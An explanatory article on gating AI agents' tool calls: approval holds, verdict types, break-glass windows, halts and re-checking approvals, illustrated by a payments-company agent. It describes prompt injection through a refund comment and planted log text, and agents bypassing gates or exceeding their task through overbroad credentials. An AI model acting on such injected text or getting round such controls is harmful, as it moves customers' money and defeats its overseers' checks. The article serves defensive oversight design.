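# Human approval and emergency suspension in the oversight of AI agents

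## What is checked before an agent acts, and what can be suspended in an emergency?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on other systems through tools, such as by running a command, changing a database record or sending a payment. In most agents, a large language model reads a task in ordinary language, picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next tool, often for many steps with nobody watching. A mistake at any step can move money or take down a service, so many companies check an agent's actions before they take effect. The check allows some actions, blocks others and holds the rest until a person approves them.

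Emergencies strain this arrangement in two opposite ways. Somebody has to stop the agent if it is doing damage, but somebody may want to switch off the check for an hour if it is blocking an urgent repair.

An operations agent at a payments company might read logs, restart unresponsive services, issue refunds and rotate credentials (replace the passwords and keys that services use to reach one another). Reading a log rarely hurts anyone, but a wrong refund costs money, and a badly timed rotation can cut the payment system off from its database.

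### The tool call and the gate

Each of these actions starts as a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments. A refund call, for example, names the refund tool and gives a payment number, an amount and a destination account. The message has no effect until another program reads it and carries it out, so the call can be checked before then. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines a tool invocation broadly, as any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. It recommends authorising each call when it is made. The common alternative is to grant broad permission at the start of a session, when nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make.

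The gate is the component outside the agent that checks each proposed action and can stop it from taking effect. It has two parts, which security engineers had named before they had agents to control. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a policy decision point as the component that computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point as the component that enforces those decisions when a request arrives. At the payments company, the decision point holds the rule that large refunds need a person's approval, and the enforcement point is the software that every refund call must pass through.

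The enforcement part can be very simple. In the design set out in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), it compares the agent's proposed act with a signed token that states what the agent may do, without interpreting intent. *Mandato* (2026) also keeps the enforcement point minimal and has the decision point look up grants of authority, revocations and quotas. The two parts need a common format for their messages. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a final standard, defines one that lets each part work without depending on the other's internal workings.

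Checks on agents differ from earlier ones mainly in where they are placed. Classical designs put the check between a user and a resource, to decide whether the user may open a particular file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places it at the action instead, so that an agent allowed to read a customer's data can still be stopped from moving the customer's funds.

### Why the gate sits outside the agent

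A rule in the agent's instructions, such as "never refund more than 200 euros without asking", would be easier to set up, but text from strangers could override it. A customer might write in the comment field of a refund form that support has already approved 5,000 euros to a new account. The agent has to read the comment to do its job, and the same model that is supposed to apply the rule determines whether the agent obeys the comment. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) add in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that even without an attacker, an agent pursuing its task in good faith can go beyond it because its credential permits more than the task requires.

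Training helps with this, as Surapani and colleagues say. Models trained to rank the operator's instructions above text from a web page propose fewer unauthorised actions. But they still propose some, and an attacker can try again. A failure rate of a few per cent may be tolerable for text quality but intolerable for irreversible payments.

Putting the check in a separate program is not enough if the agent can bypass it. An agent that holds the payment processor's key can send its own request without going through the gate. So the gate, or a connector it controls, has to hold the credentials. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the secrets exist only on the gateway. The agent refers to them by named placeholders, and the gateway fills in the real values after it authorises the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no secret to use. *aiAuthZ* also describes a second barrier, an internal network whose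 only route out is through the gateway. In *Mandato*, the tool servers accept connections only from the gate's own identity.

There is some experimental evidence that a check outside the agent prevents failures better than rules in a prompt. Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials with four models on mock versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow, comparing agents that had only prompted rules with agents behind an external gate. They counted a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action was completed. In the main comparison, the gate reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although the share completed both safely and usefully rose by about 22 percentage points in the weighted analysis. All the researchers work for Redpanda Data, and the prototype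 they tested is a simplified version of the company's product. The trials also left out production write controls and durable human approval, so the result supports placing the check outside the agent but doesn't show how well people approve refunds.

Even a well-placed gate checks only the actions that pass through it. It misses changes made through a forgotten admin console or a direct edit to the database, and *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes such bypasses from its guarantees. Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point and find the same trade-off throughout. Checks closer to the resource have more power to stop an action but may lack the task context available near the model. A gate in front of the payment processor can verify that the agent is requesting a payment of 1,840 euros, but it can't detect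 that a stranger's comment prompted the request unless the surrounding system passes that information along.

### One refund, from proposal to effect

One night a fault in the company's checkout charges several hundred customers twice. The agent reads the logs, which the gate allows without delay. It finds a customer who paid 1,840 euros twice and proposes a refund.

The agent's call first reaches the enforcement point. No money has moved, and the agent has no key to move any. The enforcement point attaches the agent's identity, which it takes from the platform and never from the call. Millstone and colleagues insist on this because an agent that could choose its own identity could also choose a looser policy. The decision point then receives the call and its context. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, that context should include who delegated the task, whether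 the instruction came from that person or from material the agent retrieved, and the class and value of the action.

The decision point returns a verdict. Suppose the company lets the agent refund up to 200 euros alone, and only to the account that paid. A refund of 35 euros to that account gets an *allow*. The gate adds the credential, forwards the call to the payment processor, and the customer has the money back. If the destination is an account that the company has never seen, the verdict is a *deny*, and the call ends there. The 1,840 euros break no rule, but they exceed what the agent may pay out alone, so this refund gets a *hold*: the call stays where it is until something further happens. (Three verdicts are the common core. Some designs have more, and Bhadane and colleagues list seven outcomes.)

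The refund also needs a decision from a member of the finance staff, the approver. She sees the proposed refund on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, as Millstone and colleagues require for any held call. *Mandato* parks the call while she decides, so that a slow answer does not keep a connection open for hours. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the agent receives only a "pending" status, without the reason, and the call is denied if no answer comes in time. Her approval alone does not release the money, because Bhadane and colleagues keep a person's approval separate from the gate's permission to run. Whatever the outcome, the verdict goes into the record.

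A *step-up approval* is a hold that ends only when an authorised person clears the action. The term comes from authentication, where a sensitive request triggers a stronger check of identity. For example, a bank's website may show a customer her balance after she enters a password, but require a one-time code before she can send money. With agents, the stronger check can be a person's judgement of the action. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used specification for connecting agents to tools, still uses the older sense. Surapani and colleagues report that its July 2026 revision includes a step-up flow in which the agent's software starts with narrow permissions and has to obtain wider ones when an operation needs them.

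### Halting the agent, or suspending the checks

"Emergency suspension" can mean two acts that have almost nothing in common except their urgency.

A *halt* suspends the agent while the gate stays on. Suppose that on the night of the double charges, the agent starts refunding customers who were charged correctly. The engineer on duty halts it, and no more refunds go out. The company gives up the agent's work for safety, which can cause problems. Customers who are owed money wait longer, and if the agent was halfway through rotating credentials, some services now have the new key and others the old one.

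A *break-glass window* is a limited period in which the operator suspends some or all of the gate's checks while the agent goes on working. The company gives up safety to keep the work going. The name comes from fire alarm boxes with a pane of glass over the handle, which anyone can break in a fire and which shows afterward that somebody did. Hospitals and IT departments borrowed the term for emergency access to computer systems. In a crisis, for example, a doctor can open a patient's record that she ordinarily has no right to see, and the system logs the access for later review. Bhadane and colleagues use the term in roughly this older sense when they require that privileged access be "break-glass and logged". In the hospital, however, a person gets more access and answers for how she uses it, whereas in an agent's break-glass window the agent's actions run unchecked, possibly many a minute.

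People open emergency windows because gates tend to stop everything when they fail. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* points out that when every decision goes through the control system, a failure there means that even a harmless action can't be authorised. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the gate denies an action even if only the evidence store is unreachable. Suppose the fault at the payments company takes down the decision point along with the checkout. The agent has found the service that needs a restart, but the gate blocks the restart, and customers cannot pay. An engineer could restart the service by hand if she has the access and knows which service it is. Otherwise, the company may want to open a window.

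If the gate holds the credentials, shutting it down entirely leaves the agent unable to act. During a suspension window, the gate must therefore keep running in a mode where the enforcement point forwards calls without waiting for a decision, though it can still record them.

More people should be able to order a halt than to open a window. A mistaken halt usually causes some delay, which is a reason to let everyone on the on-call rota, and probably the fraud team, order one. A mistaken window can cost customers money, which is a reason to limit that power to a few people, for example the person leading the incident response together with someone from security who is not working on the repair. They should follow rules the company wrote before the incident. The agent may reasonably ask for its own halt, but it should never be able to open a window.

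The worst case is an operator who mistakes one situation for the other. Suppose planted text in a log leads the agent to propose several odd credential rotations, and the gate denies each one. A tired engineer could conclude that the gate is broken and is blocking the repair. She needs a halt, but the pressure of the incident pushes her towards an emergency window instead.

### How far such gates are in use

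Approval prompts are common in agent products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026, including the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and found that 15 ask users to approve individual operations as they come up. Fourteen let users write policies, but that count somewhat overstates the protection in place, because many of those policies are plain-language files that the model itself has to follow. A gate outside the model is meant to replace that reliance on the model's compliance.

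ISACA (2026), an association of IT audit and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in the field. Thirty-six per cent said that people in their organisation approve most AI-generated actions before execution, 26% said that people review selected decisions afterwards, and 20% did not know what human oversight there was. Fifty-six per cent did not know how quickly they could stop an AI system in a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. ISACA's later summary of the poll (2026) adds that only 12% have a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. These are respondents' impressions, and "AI system" covers much more than agents.

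*Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?*, from the data security vendor Kiteworks, draws on a smaller survey, of 225 leaders in late 2025. Of those surveyed, 59% had human checkpoints and 58% monitored continuously, but 60% could not terminate a misbehaving agent. The 59% does not necessarily contradict ISACA's 36%, since a company can have a checkpoint that covers very few of its agent's actions.

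An opinion article published by ISACA argues that most enterprise deployments have "instrumentation without intervention", meaning that they can log what happened but cannot interrupt what is about to happen. The article gives no count, so "most" is its author's judgement, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. Many companies can already score risk and classify data to decide whether an action should go ahead, but the action proceeds anyway because no control is in place to stop it before it runs. The logs also have gaps. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions back to a human sponsor in all their environments.

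## Which verdict should an action get?

The refund example used only three verdicts, allow, deny and hold. Published designs give the gate between two and seven, and different designs sometimes use the same word for different verdicts. An operator who connects one supplier's agent to another supplier's gate needs to know how each verdict affects the agent and what must happen before a waiting action can proceed.

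### Five sets of verdicts

AuthZEN's Authorization API 1.0 has the smallest set of verdicts. Its decision is either true, which means the action may run, or false, which means it may not.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate with three verdicts: permit, defer and deny. A deferred action waits until a person permits or denies it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out an open specification for gates that requires five verdicts: allow, deny, modify, step-up and defer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in which operators register every agent under a legally responsible person. Its gate returns allow, deny, escalate or forward. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) instead describes six ways of interrupting an agent: pause,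 escalate, narrow, modify, defer and rollback. An interruption can come at any of seven points, from forming a plan to sealing the record.

| What happens to the action | AuthZEN | Fatmi | Errico | Blycha and colleagues | Tallam | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It runs as proposed | true | permit | allow | allow | no interruption | Nothing to wait for |
| It does not run | false | deny | deny | deny | pause without end | Nothing; the agent needs another plan |
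| It waits for a person | – | defer | step-up | escalate | escalate | The person's answer, or a timeout |
| It waits for information or a condition | – | – | defer | – | pause, defer | The information arrives, or time runs out |
| It goes to another decision point | – | – | – | forward | – | A verdict from there |
| It runs in a changed form | – | – | modify | – | modify | Nothing to wait for |
| It runs, but the agent has fewer rights | – | – | – | – | narrow | The end of the tool call, in the published example |
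| It has run, and the system undoes it | – | – | – | – | rollback | The reversing steps are complete |

The verdict "defer" means different things in different designs. In Errico's specification, a deferred action waits because the gate lacks information, but in Fatmi's design it waits for a person, which makes it a step-up approval. If an operator connects the two without translating the term, an action may be held for more information while no approver knows that it needs approval.

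Deferrals, step-up approvals and pauses also differ in what happens when their time limits expire. Errico requires a time limit on every deferral, with denial as the default result, and forbids letting the action through when the time runs out. For step-up approvals, he requires a configurable time limit but only recommends denial when it expires. Tallam's pause has an optional time limit, after which the agent resumes from where it stopped. If the pause sits at the last point before a payment is sent, the operator has to make sure that resuming triggers a fresh check and not the payment itself.

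### Does each extra verdict change anything?

Each additional verdict requires more rules and test cases, so it is worth adding only if it changes what happens to at least one action.

A decision point that returns only true or false can still support step-up approval, as long as another component stores the waiting call and has a record of whom to ask. When the decision point returns false for the refund of 1,840 euros, the enforcement point can hold the call, ask the approver, and send the same request again with the approval attached. The decision point then returns true. Without this arrangement, somebody in finance has to notice the refusal and pay the customer by hand. Fatmi makes the waiting explicit, so when an agent proposes the same action several times, all the copies wait for one approval. In his own test on a single machine, 500 threads waiting on one action all received the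 same answer.

Deferral spares the approver questions that a computer can settle. Errico requires it in three situations: a rule refers to a fact that the session does not contain yet, two rules of equal priority conflict, or a confidence score (if the gate computes one) falls below the operator's threshold. Suppose the refund rule requires that the original payment has settled, and the processor has not confirmed this yet. The gate can check again in ten minutes without involving anyone in finance. No new fact will resolve a conflict between two rules, so someone has to fix the rules, and that person is probably not the finance approver.

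Deferral also creates queues. In the same specification, any action that depends on the result of a deferred one must also wait, while unrelated actions should continue. Once the number of waiting actions exceeds a configurable limit, the gate denies new ones.

With a modify verdict, the gate corrects the call itself, so the agent doesn't have to correct it and propose it again, as it would after a plain denial. In Tallam's example, the gate replaces a sensitive identifier in the call with a stand-in token, which seems harmless. Modification is safest for details that the agent has no reason to think about, because the agent receives the changed call as if it had been the original. If the gate reduces the refund from 1,840 euros to 200, the agent continues as though 200 had been right, and may close the case while the company still owes the customer 1,640.

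Narrowing limits what the agent can do next. For example, the gate may let the agent use a tool but cut the tool's access from all customer records to the one the task concerns. A gate that remembers the session could often get the same result by denying later calls. However, it could not block reads that the tool makes internally, because those never pass through the gate, so the narrower access is the only protection against them.

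Under the forward verdict, the gate sends the event to the decision point of the agent's home organisation, or to one that two organisations have named in a contract, and the agent waits for a decision. A payments company that runs its own agent behind its own gate would never need this verdict, but two banks whose agents pay each other might, because each bank's rules cover only part of the decision.

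Rollback applies after an action has run, so it is not a verdict on a proposed action. The system returns to a saved state and carries out a reversing action for each step taken since. Tallam describes it as the most demanding of his six interruptions. It cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email, and when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's steps can conflict with what another has done. An operator can rely on rollback instead of a hold only for actions already shown to be reversible.

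Tallam also argues that the ordinary allow-or-deny engine is a special case of his scheme. If the scheme keeps only the checkpoint where the action is about to take effect, and the only answers there are allow and an endless pause, an observer at the boundary sees the same behaviour. This is true for the payment processor, which receives nothing whether the action is denied or paused forever. But an agent can try another route after a denial, while a paused agent just waits, so there is good reason to keep an explicit deny. Tallam also claims that no production system needs an intervention outside the six, though he acknowledges that his argument is structural and not a formal proof.

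### A checker that may decline to answer

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a checker is more accurate when it can answer "cannot tell" instead of guessing. The checker was an AI model, Llama-3.3-70B, which read actions that a retail customer-service agent planned to take and had to accept, reject or defer. Deferring meant that it could neither approve nor fault the final action with the information it had.

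The researchers started from correct plans and made faulty copies by replacing the final action with a wrong one that the shop's system would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. This gave them 200 faulty cases but only 31 correct ones. They also varied how many planned actions the model read at once, from one to eight, always ending at the same action. Planned actions have not run yet, so the model had fewer results from earlier steps when it read a longer stretch.

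| Actions read at once | Correct cases deferred | Faulty cases deferred | Correct cases rejected, of those decided | Faulty cases caught, of those decided | Gap between the last two, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 16.1% | 74.0% | 57.9 |
| 2 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% | 62.3 |
| 3 | 32.3% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 79.9% | 60.8 |
| 5 | 45.2% | 41.5% | 47.1% | 77.8% | 30.7 |
| 8 | 61.3% | 38.0% | 75.0% | 92.7% | 17.7 |

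The gap in the last column, computed before rounding, measures how well the model told faulty actions from correct ones. At eight actions the model deferred 95 times, and it gave a missing observation as the reason for 93 of them. Even with the option to defer, it was unreliable on the cases it chose to decide, rejecting 9 of the 12 correct ones. Counting the deferrals as verdicts still leaves the gap at eight actions well below the 58 points at one action. It is about 5 points if they count as rejections and 29 if they count as acceptances.

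In a second set of tasks, programs that work across several apps, the number of actions the model read made less difference. When it read more than one, it deferred on 17.5% to 29% of the correct cases, and its ability to tell faulty cases from correct ones showed no clear change between two actions and eight.

The table's row for one action is the closest match for a gate that checks calls one at a time, and in that row the model never deferred. Its deferrals on longer sequences do seem to reflect missing information. When Han and colleagues gave the same model the missing results in a separate run with only accept and reject, its rejections of correct eight-action cases fell from 94% to 29%. So deferral looks useful when the gate can fetch the missing fact, and much less useful as a general remedy for a poor checker. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and 31 correct retail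 cases. Adding deferral also changed the prompt, so the researchers warn against comparing the levels in the table with those in their two-verdict runs.

### What puts an action in one tier or another

The operator has to do most of the sorting before any action arrives, by writing a policy that assigns each class of action to a verdict tier.

Reversibility is the usual starting point. Tallam has operators classify actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and explicitly authorise the non-compensable ones. At the payments company, a service restart is over in a minute. A mistaken refund is only partially compensable, because the company can ask for the money back but the customer may have spent it. The agent can reverse a credential rotation if the old key stays valid for a day, but not if the rotation destroys the key immediately. Errico also warns about cascading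 effects, where one action triggers changes in connected systems. For example, a credential rotation may cause payments to fail, and switching back to the old key does not recover them.

The size of the loss matters separately, and a limit on each action does not cap the total. An agent allowed to refund up to 200 euros on its own can send 300 refunds of 35 euros, a total of 10,500 euros, without any being held. Blycha and colleagues therefore set value ceilings both for each agent and for a group of agents together, because limits on individual agents do not cap the group's total.

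An action that has effects outside the organisation deserves more caution than one that has the same effects inside it. If the agent writes a wrong value into the company's database, the company can correct it. Once money or customer data has reached an outsider, the company needs that outsider's cooperation to undo the mistake, and it may owe explanations to people who never dealt with the agent.

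Sometimes the law determines the tier, regardless of the amount. Blycha and colleagues discuss government decisions that a statute reserves for a particular officer, and their gate escalates each of these to that officer. They cite a 2018 Australian ruling in which a majority of the court held that a computer-generated letter did not record a decision, because there is no decision until an authorised officer has actually reached a conclusion. If an agent cancels a licence by itself, the cancellation may therefore have no legal force, even if it was correct.

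Official guidance on agents is less specific than this. All the national AI policies that Blycha and colleagues survey require a responsible person. The Australian parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended a risk-based framework with human oversight and ongoing monitoring. An operator who follows such a recommendation still has to decide which actions a person must see, and at what amount.

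Uncertainty depends on the information the gate has, and it can put a routine action into a higher tier for one night. In Errico's example, which fits the payments company well, an agent starts a credential rotation outside the maintenance window, the request behind it is vague, and nothing earlier in the session explains it. The rotation may be a sensible response to a leaked key or the result of planted text. The gate doesn't have enough information to distinguish the two, so it should not have to choose between allow and deny yet.

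Combinations of actions are the hardest to sort because each step passes on its own. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but if it does one after the other, it may be leaking the records. In Errico's design, the gate keeps a running record of the session that includes each action, its result, and labels derived from them, such as "has read personal data". Rules can refer to this record, and his sample rule denies an email to any outside address once the session contains personal data. If the gate cannot classify some data, it has to treat that data as having the highest sensitivity level in use.

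He also suggests measuring how far the agent has drifted from its task. The gate converts the original request and the proposed action into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and computes

distance = 1 − cosine similarity(request, action).

A large distance can trigger an alert, a deferral or a request for approval. This may catch an agent that starts on a refund and ends up reading personnel files. It is unlikely to catch a refund to a thief's account, which is about as close in meaning to the request as a refund to the customer's. Errico makes the measure optional and sets no universal threshold.

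A record of one session also misses cases where an agent reads the data in one session and sends the email in the next. Tallam would intervene earlier, when the agent forms its plan, so that the gate can judge the whole sequence before any step runs. But he says this is the point where current agent software offers the least explicit hook.

### AARM's four classes and the order of the rules

Errico uses these considerations to sort actions into four classes. The rule for an action gives a starting verdict, and the context of the session can change it. The examples below are his, adapted to the payments company.

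| Class | Answer from the rule alone | What the context adds | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Deny | The gate ignores it | Deny | Dropping the production payments database |
| Context-dependent deny | Allow | It conflicts with the task | Deny | Emailing an outsider after reading customer records |
| Context-dependent allow | Deny | It confirms the task | Allow or step-up | Deleting test records that the engineer asked the agent to clear |
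| Context-dependent defer | Allow or deny | It is missing or contradictory | Defer | Rotating a credential outside the maintenance window |

If the context adds nothing, the rule's verdict stands. Forbidden actions are hard denies, which no approval can override. A justification, such as an urgent order from the chief executive, makes no difference because the gate does not evaluate justifications for these actions.

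The context-dependent allow is the most worrying class because it lets context turn a denial into permission. If a model judges whether the context fits, an attacker who can plant text in the context can get a destructive action allowed. Blycha and colleagues rule this out with an architecture in which a machine-learning component can deny an action, escalate it or require a further approval, but can never turn a deny into an allow. This stricter rule seems right for anything that moves money. An operator can still let context lift a denial if the context comes from a source that the agent cannot write to, such as the engineer's own signed ticket.

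A gate's position affects what it can observe about the task, and so also limits which classes it can apply. According to Errico, a network gateway can only partly support the context-dependent allow class, while a monitor inside the operating system can enforce the forbidden class well but the others barely or not at all.

Several rules can match one action, so their order matters. A simple order is deny, then allow, then ask. The gate checks for a matching deny rule first, so an allow rule can't override a hard deny. If no deny rule matches, it checks for an allow rule, and if none matches, it asks a person. This keeps routine work away from the approver and sends new kinds of action to a person by default.

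Stopping at the first matching rule can fail when an allow rule is too broad. Suppose the company allows refunds up to 200 euros but requires the gate to ask about any refund to an account the customer changed in the past week. A refund of 150 euros to an account changed yesterday matches the allow rule first, so the gate never reaches the ask rule. The company has to write the exception into the allow rule or check the ask rules before the allow rules. Errico instead gives rules numbered priorities, such as 1,000 for his sample ban on dropping a database and 100 for the rule about outside email. If rules with the same priority conflict, the gate defers the action. An allow in his scheme is also provisional, because the gate then compares the action with the session.

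Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, sorts actions in two stages. The developer of a tool first marks each of its actions as always, never or maybe needing approval. A language model then checks only the "maybe" actions, case by case, and decides whether to ask the user. Developers keep control of the clear cases, and users see fewer prompts than if every "maybe" action needed approval. But the model can let a "maybe" action go ahead without approval, and it may be reading the same planted text as the agent. For that reason, refunds to new accounts at the payments company should be marked "always".

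### When is a hold worth its cost?

Someone still has to choose the threshold in a rule like "refunds above 200 euros need approval", and a rough calculation of expected cost helps. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action runs, c the chance that the approver stops a wrong action, and k the cost of the review, including the delay.

If the action runs without review, the expected loss is p × L. With a hold, a wrong action gets through only when the approver misses it, so the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − c), but the company pays k every time. The hold saves money when

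p × L × c > k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent proposes a $2,000 refund. One such refund in a hundred is wrong (p = 0.01), a wrong one loses the full amount, and a review costs $3. If the approver stops half of the wrong refunds (c = 0.5), a hold saves $10 on average, more than the review costs, so the gate should hold the refund. In an experiment with real approvers, however, the catch rate was only 13.6%. With c = 0.136, the saving drops to $2.72, which is less than the cost of the review, so a hold is no longer justified.

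With the other inputs fixed, the break-even catch rate is 15%. An approver who catches half the errors is worth asking about refunds above $600, and one who catches 13.6% only about refunds above roughly $2,200. The result is also sensitive to p, the share of refunds that are wrong, which few operators will know well. If p is 1.2% instead of 1%, the weaker approver saves $3.26 and the hold is worth its cost again.

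The sorting criteria fit into the same formula. Reversibility lowers L. If the company usually recovers 80% of a mistaken refund, the loss is $400, and even the better approver saves only $2. Uncertainty raises p. For combinations of actions, the operator has to apply the formula to the whole series. A single refund of $35 never justifies a hold at these rates, but if the agent has misread the logs, 300 such refunds may all be wrong, for a loss of $10,500. One review of the whole batch then saves about $14 even at the low catch rate, provided the review still costs around $3.

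The formula leaves out the harm an approver does by refusing correct actions. If she refuses a correct action with probability f, and each refusal costs m, the right-hand side becomes k + (1 − p) × f × m. With invented values of 2% for f and $40 for m, that adds 79 cents. Han and colleagues weigh false rejections against missed errors in the same way when they compare automatic checkers. The term grows quickly as a checker rejects more actions, because nearly all the actions it checks are correct.

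An action that fails the test should not automatically get an allow. The formula compares a hold only with letting the action run unchecked, which in the example still loses an average of $20 per refund. A company that followed the formula literally would respond to careless reviewing by reviewing less, even though a low c means that the review is poor and is no evidence that the refund is safe.

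Other measures may work better than both options. The gate can defer the refund until the processor confirms the double charge, which lowers p. The company can delay the payout by a day so that someone can still cancel it, which lowers L. It can show the approver the two original payments side by side, which may improve c. Or the gate can deny the refund and leave it to the finance staff, who then have to look into the case themselves instead of simply pressing a button.

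Averages also mislead when a single loss could bankrupt the company. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million and the approver catches half the errors, review saves an average of $2.50, too little to justify a hold. Few boards would accept that reasoning. Such actions should get a hard deny, or a limit that makes the loss impossible, regardless of the estimate of p.

The value of k also varies, because an approver can read only so many requests in an hour, and each one delays the rest. Blycha and colleagues let operators cap the rate of escalations for each agent and for a group of agents. When a group exceeds its cap, the gate narrows what the agents may do, or stops them from making more copies of themselves, until the responsible person has caught up.

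## What must happen between a hold and the action?

Even after an approver says yes, the action should not start until the gate confirms that the approval is for that particular action and that the current rules allow it. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) sets out the steps between the hold and the action as an extension to AuthZEN's true-or-false interface. The profile is a first draft from June 2026, and its details can still change. It has some backing, since the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that month that its AuthZEN working group had approved it as an official working group draft.

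Without a procedure of this kind, companies improvise. In a blog post about the draft, McGuinness describes what usually happens. An agent's request is refused, somebody pages a colleague in a chat channel, the colleague clicks approve, and someone widens an allowlist to let the agent through. Nothing ties the approval to the refused request, and nobody later removes the exception.

### One credential rotation, step by step

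Suppose at 02:10 the agent finds the payments database password printed in a log. It proposes to replace the password and keep the old one valid for 24 hours so no service loses its connection. Company policy requires a person's approval for any password change on that database, so the gate holds the call.

In AuthZEN's terms, the hold is a denial with directions for requesting approval (the identifiers here are shortened):

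```json
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-71",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
      "template": "credential_rotation",
      "expires_at": "2026-10-05T02:20:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The decision is false, so nothing may run. The `access_request` object distinguishes this hold from a hard deny, because the decision point may include it only when an approval could change the decision. The `evaluation_id` identifies this refusal. The expiry time gives the enforcement point ten minutes to ask for approval, though the approver may take longer to answer.

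The enforcement point now sends an access request to the approval service, which may be part of the gate or the company's existing ticketing system. The request repeats the agent's identity, the action, the target and the evaluation identifier. If these do not match the refused call, the service rejects the request. Otherwise it returns a task handle with an identifier, the status "pending" and an address for checking that status. The agent's software can store the handle and do other work, and a new process can resume the rotation hours later, even after a restart.

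At 02:31 the security engineer on call approves. The status changes to "approved", and the result contains an approval identifier and an end time. The enforcement point then puts the question to the decision point again, with the approval attached:

```json
{
  "subject": {"type": "agent", "id": "ops-agent"},
  "action": {
    "name": "rotate",
    "properties": {"old_password_valid_hours": 24}
  },
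  "resource": {"type": "credential", "id": "payments-db"},
  "context": {
    "approval": {
      "id": "apr-88",
      "approved_at": "2026-10-05T02:31:00Z",
      "approved_until": "2026-10-05T03:01:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

Only if this second answer is true does the rotation run.

A request can have the status "approved" without a person having looked at it, because McGuinness allows a rule engine, a risk score or another AI model to act as the approver. A company that wants a human decision on rotations has to configure the approval service to require one.

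### Why approval does not itself grant access

Suppose that at 02:40, nine minutes after the approval, the database team starts moving the payments database to a standby server. The standby accepts only the old password, so the team adds a rule that forbids rotations until the move is over. The agent has been restarting another service and returns to the rotation at 02:45. If the approval alone were enough, the agent would change the password, and every service that had picked up the new one would fail to log in to the standby. If the gate instead re-evaluates the request, it applies the rules in force at 02:45 and denies the rotation.

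Security engineers call this the gap between the time of check and the time of use. It exists in any system that checks first and acts later, but human approval lengthens it from milliseconds to minutes or days. McGuinness considers it the main failure of ticket-based access, where an approval given for one occasion remains usable long after the reason for it has gone.

When the second check fails, the draft recommends that the decision point return a reason, so that the enforcement point does not simply keep trying:

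| Reason code | What has happened | Default next step |
|---|---|---|
| `approval_expired` | The approval has run out, or somebody has revoked it | Ask for a new approval |
| `out_of_scope` | The approval is valid but does not cover this action | Ask for a new approval |
| `grant_pending` | Another system has not yet recorded the new right | Try again later |
| `policy_denied` | Current policy or risk rules out the action | Stop |
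| `approval_unverifiable` | The gate cannot confirm the approval or match it to the request | Stop |

In the example, the code is `policy_denied`. The company should also notify the engineer, who may otherwise go back to bed believing that the leaked password will soon stop working.

Fatmi arrives at the same rule from a different direction. In his design, the verdict is a function of three inputs, the action A, the policy P and the recorded state of the system S:

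verdict = Eval(A, P, S).

The same inputs give the same verdict, so resubmitting the rotation with nothing changed produces another hold. An approval changes the state from S to S′, which records that the engineer has cleared the action. The gate then runs the same function on S′. If the policy is unchanged, Eval(A, P, S′) can return a permit. If the database team has meanwhile tightened the policy to P′, Eval(A, P′, S′) returns a denial. The approval application never releases an action itself, so a bug there cannot send a forbidden action straight to the database.

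The extra check takes little time. Fatmi measured a median of 2.24 milliseconds for a full decision on a single machine, while the engineer in the example took 21 minutes.

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) also requires re-evaluation. In an emergency, this means that a halt ordered after the approval overrides the approval. AADP is an individual Internet-Draft, one person's proposal to the body that writes the internet's technical standards. The September 2026 version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

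A short gap remains even after the second check, because the action still has to reach its target. Saha lets the gate attach a deadline to each permit, after which the permit is void. He also covers a crash that happens after the enforcement point has sent the rotation but before it receives a response. The enforcement point must not try again unless it can establish that the first attempt had no effect, because a retry could replace the password that the services had just started to use.

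Re-evaluation also cannot catch a change if the gate has no rule that covers it or no data about it. Suppose an engineer replaced the leaked password by hand at 02:35. If no rule refers to recent rotations, the second check passes and the agent replaces the password again. A rule against rotating the same credential twice within an hour would prevent this, provided the gate has access to the time of the last rotation.

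### What an approval must be tied to

Re-evaluation works only if the gate can tell what the approver agreed to. Each missing tie leaves room for a different failure:

| The approval is not tied to | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The exact action and arguments | The engineer approves a 24-hour overlap, but the agent destroys the old password immediately |
| The target | The agent uses an approval for a test database on the production database |
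| The requester | A second agent uses an approval that the first one obtained |
| The approver | Someone without authority clears the rotation, and nobody can later establish who did |
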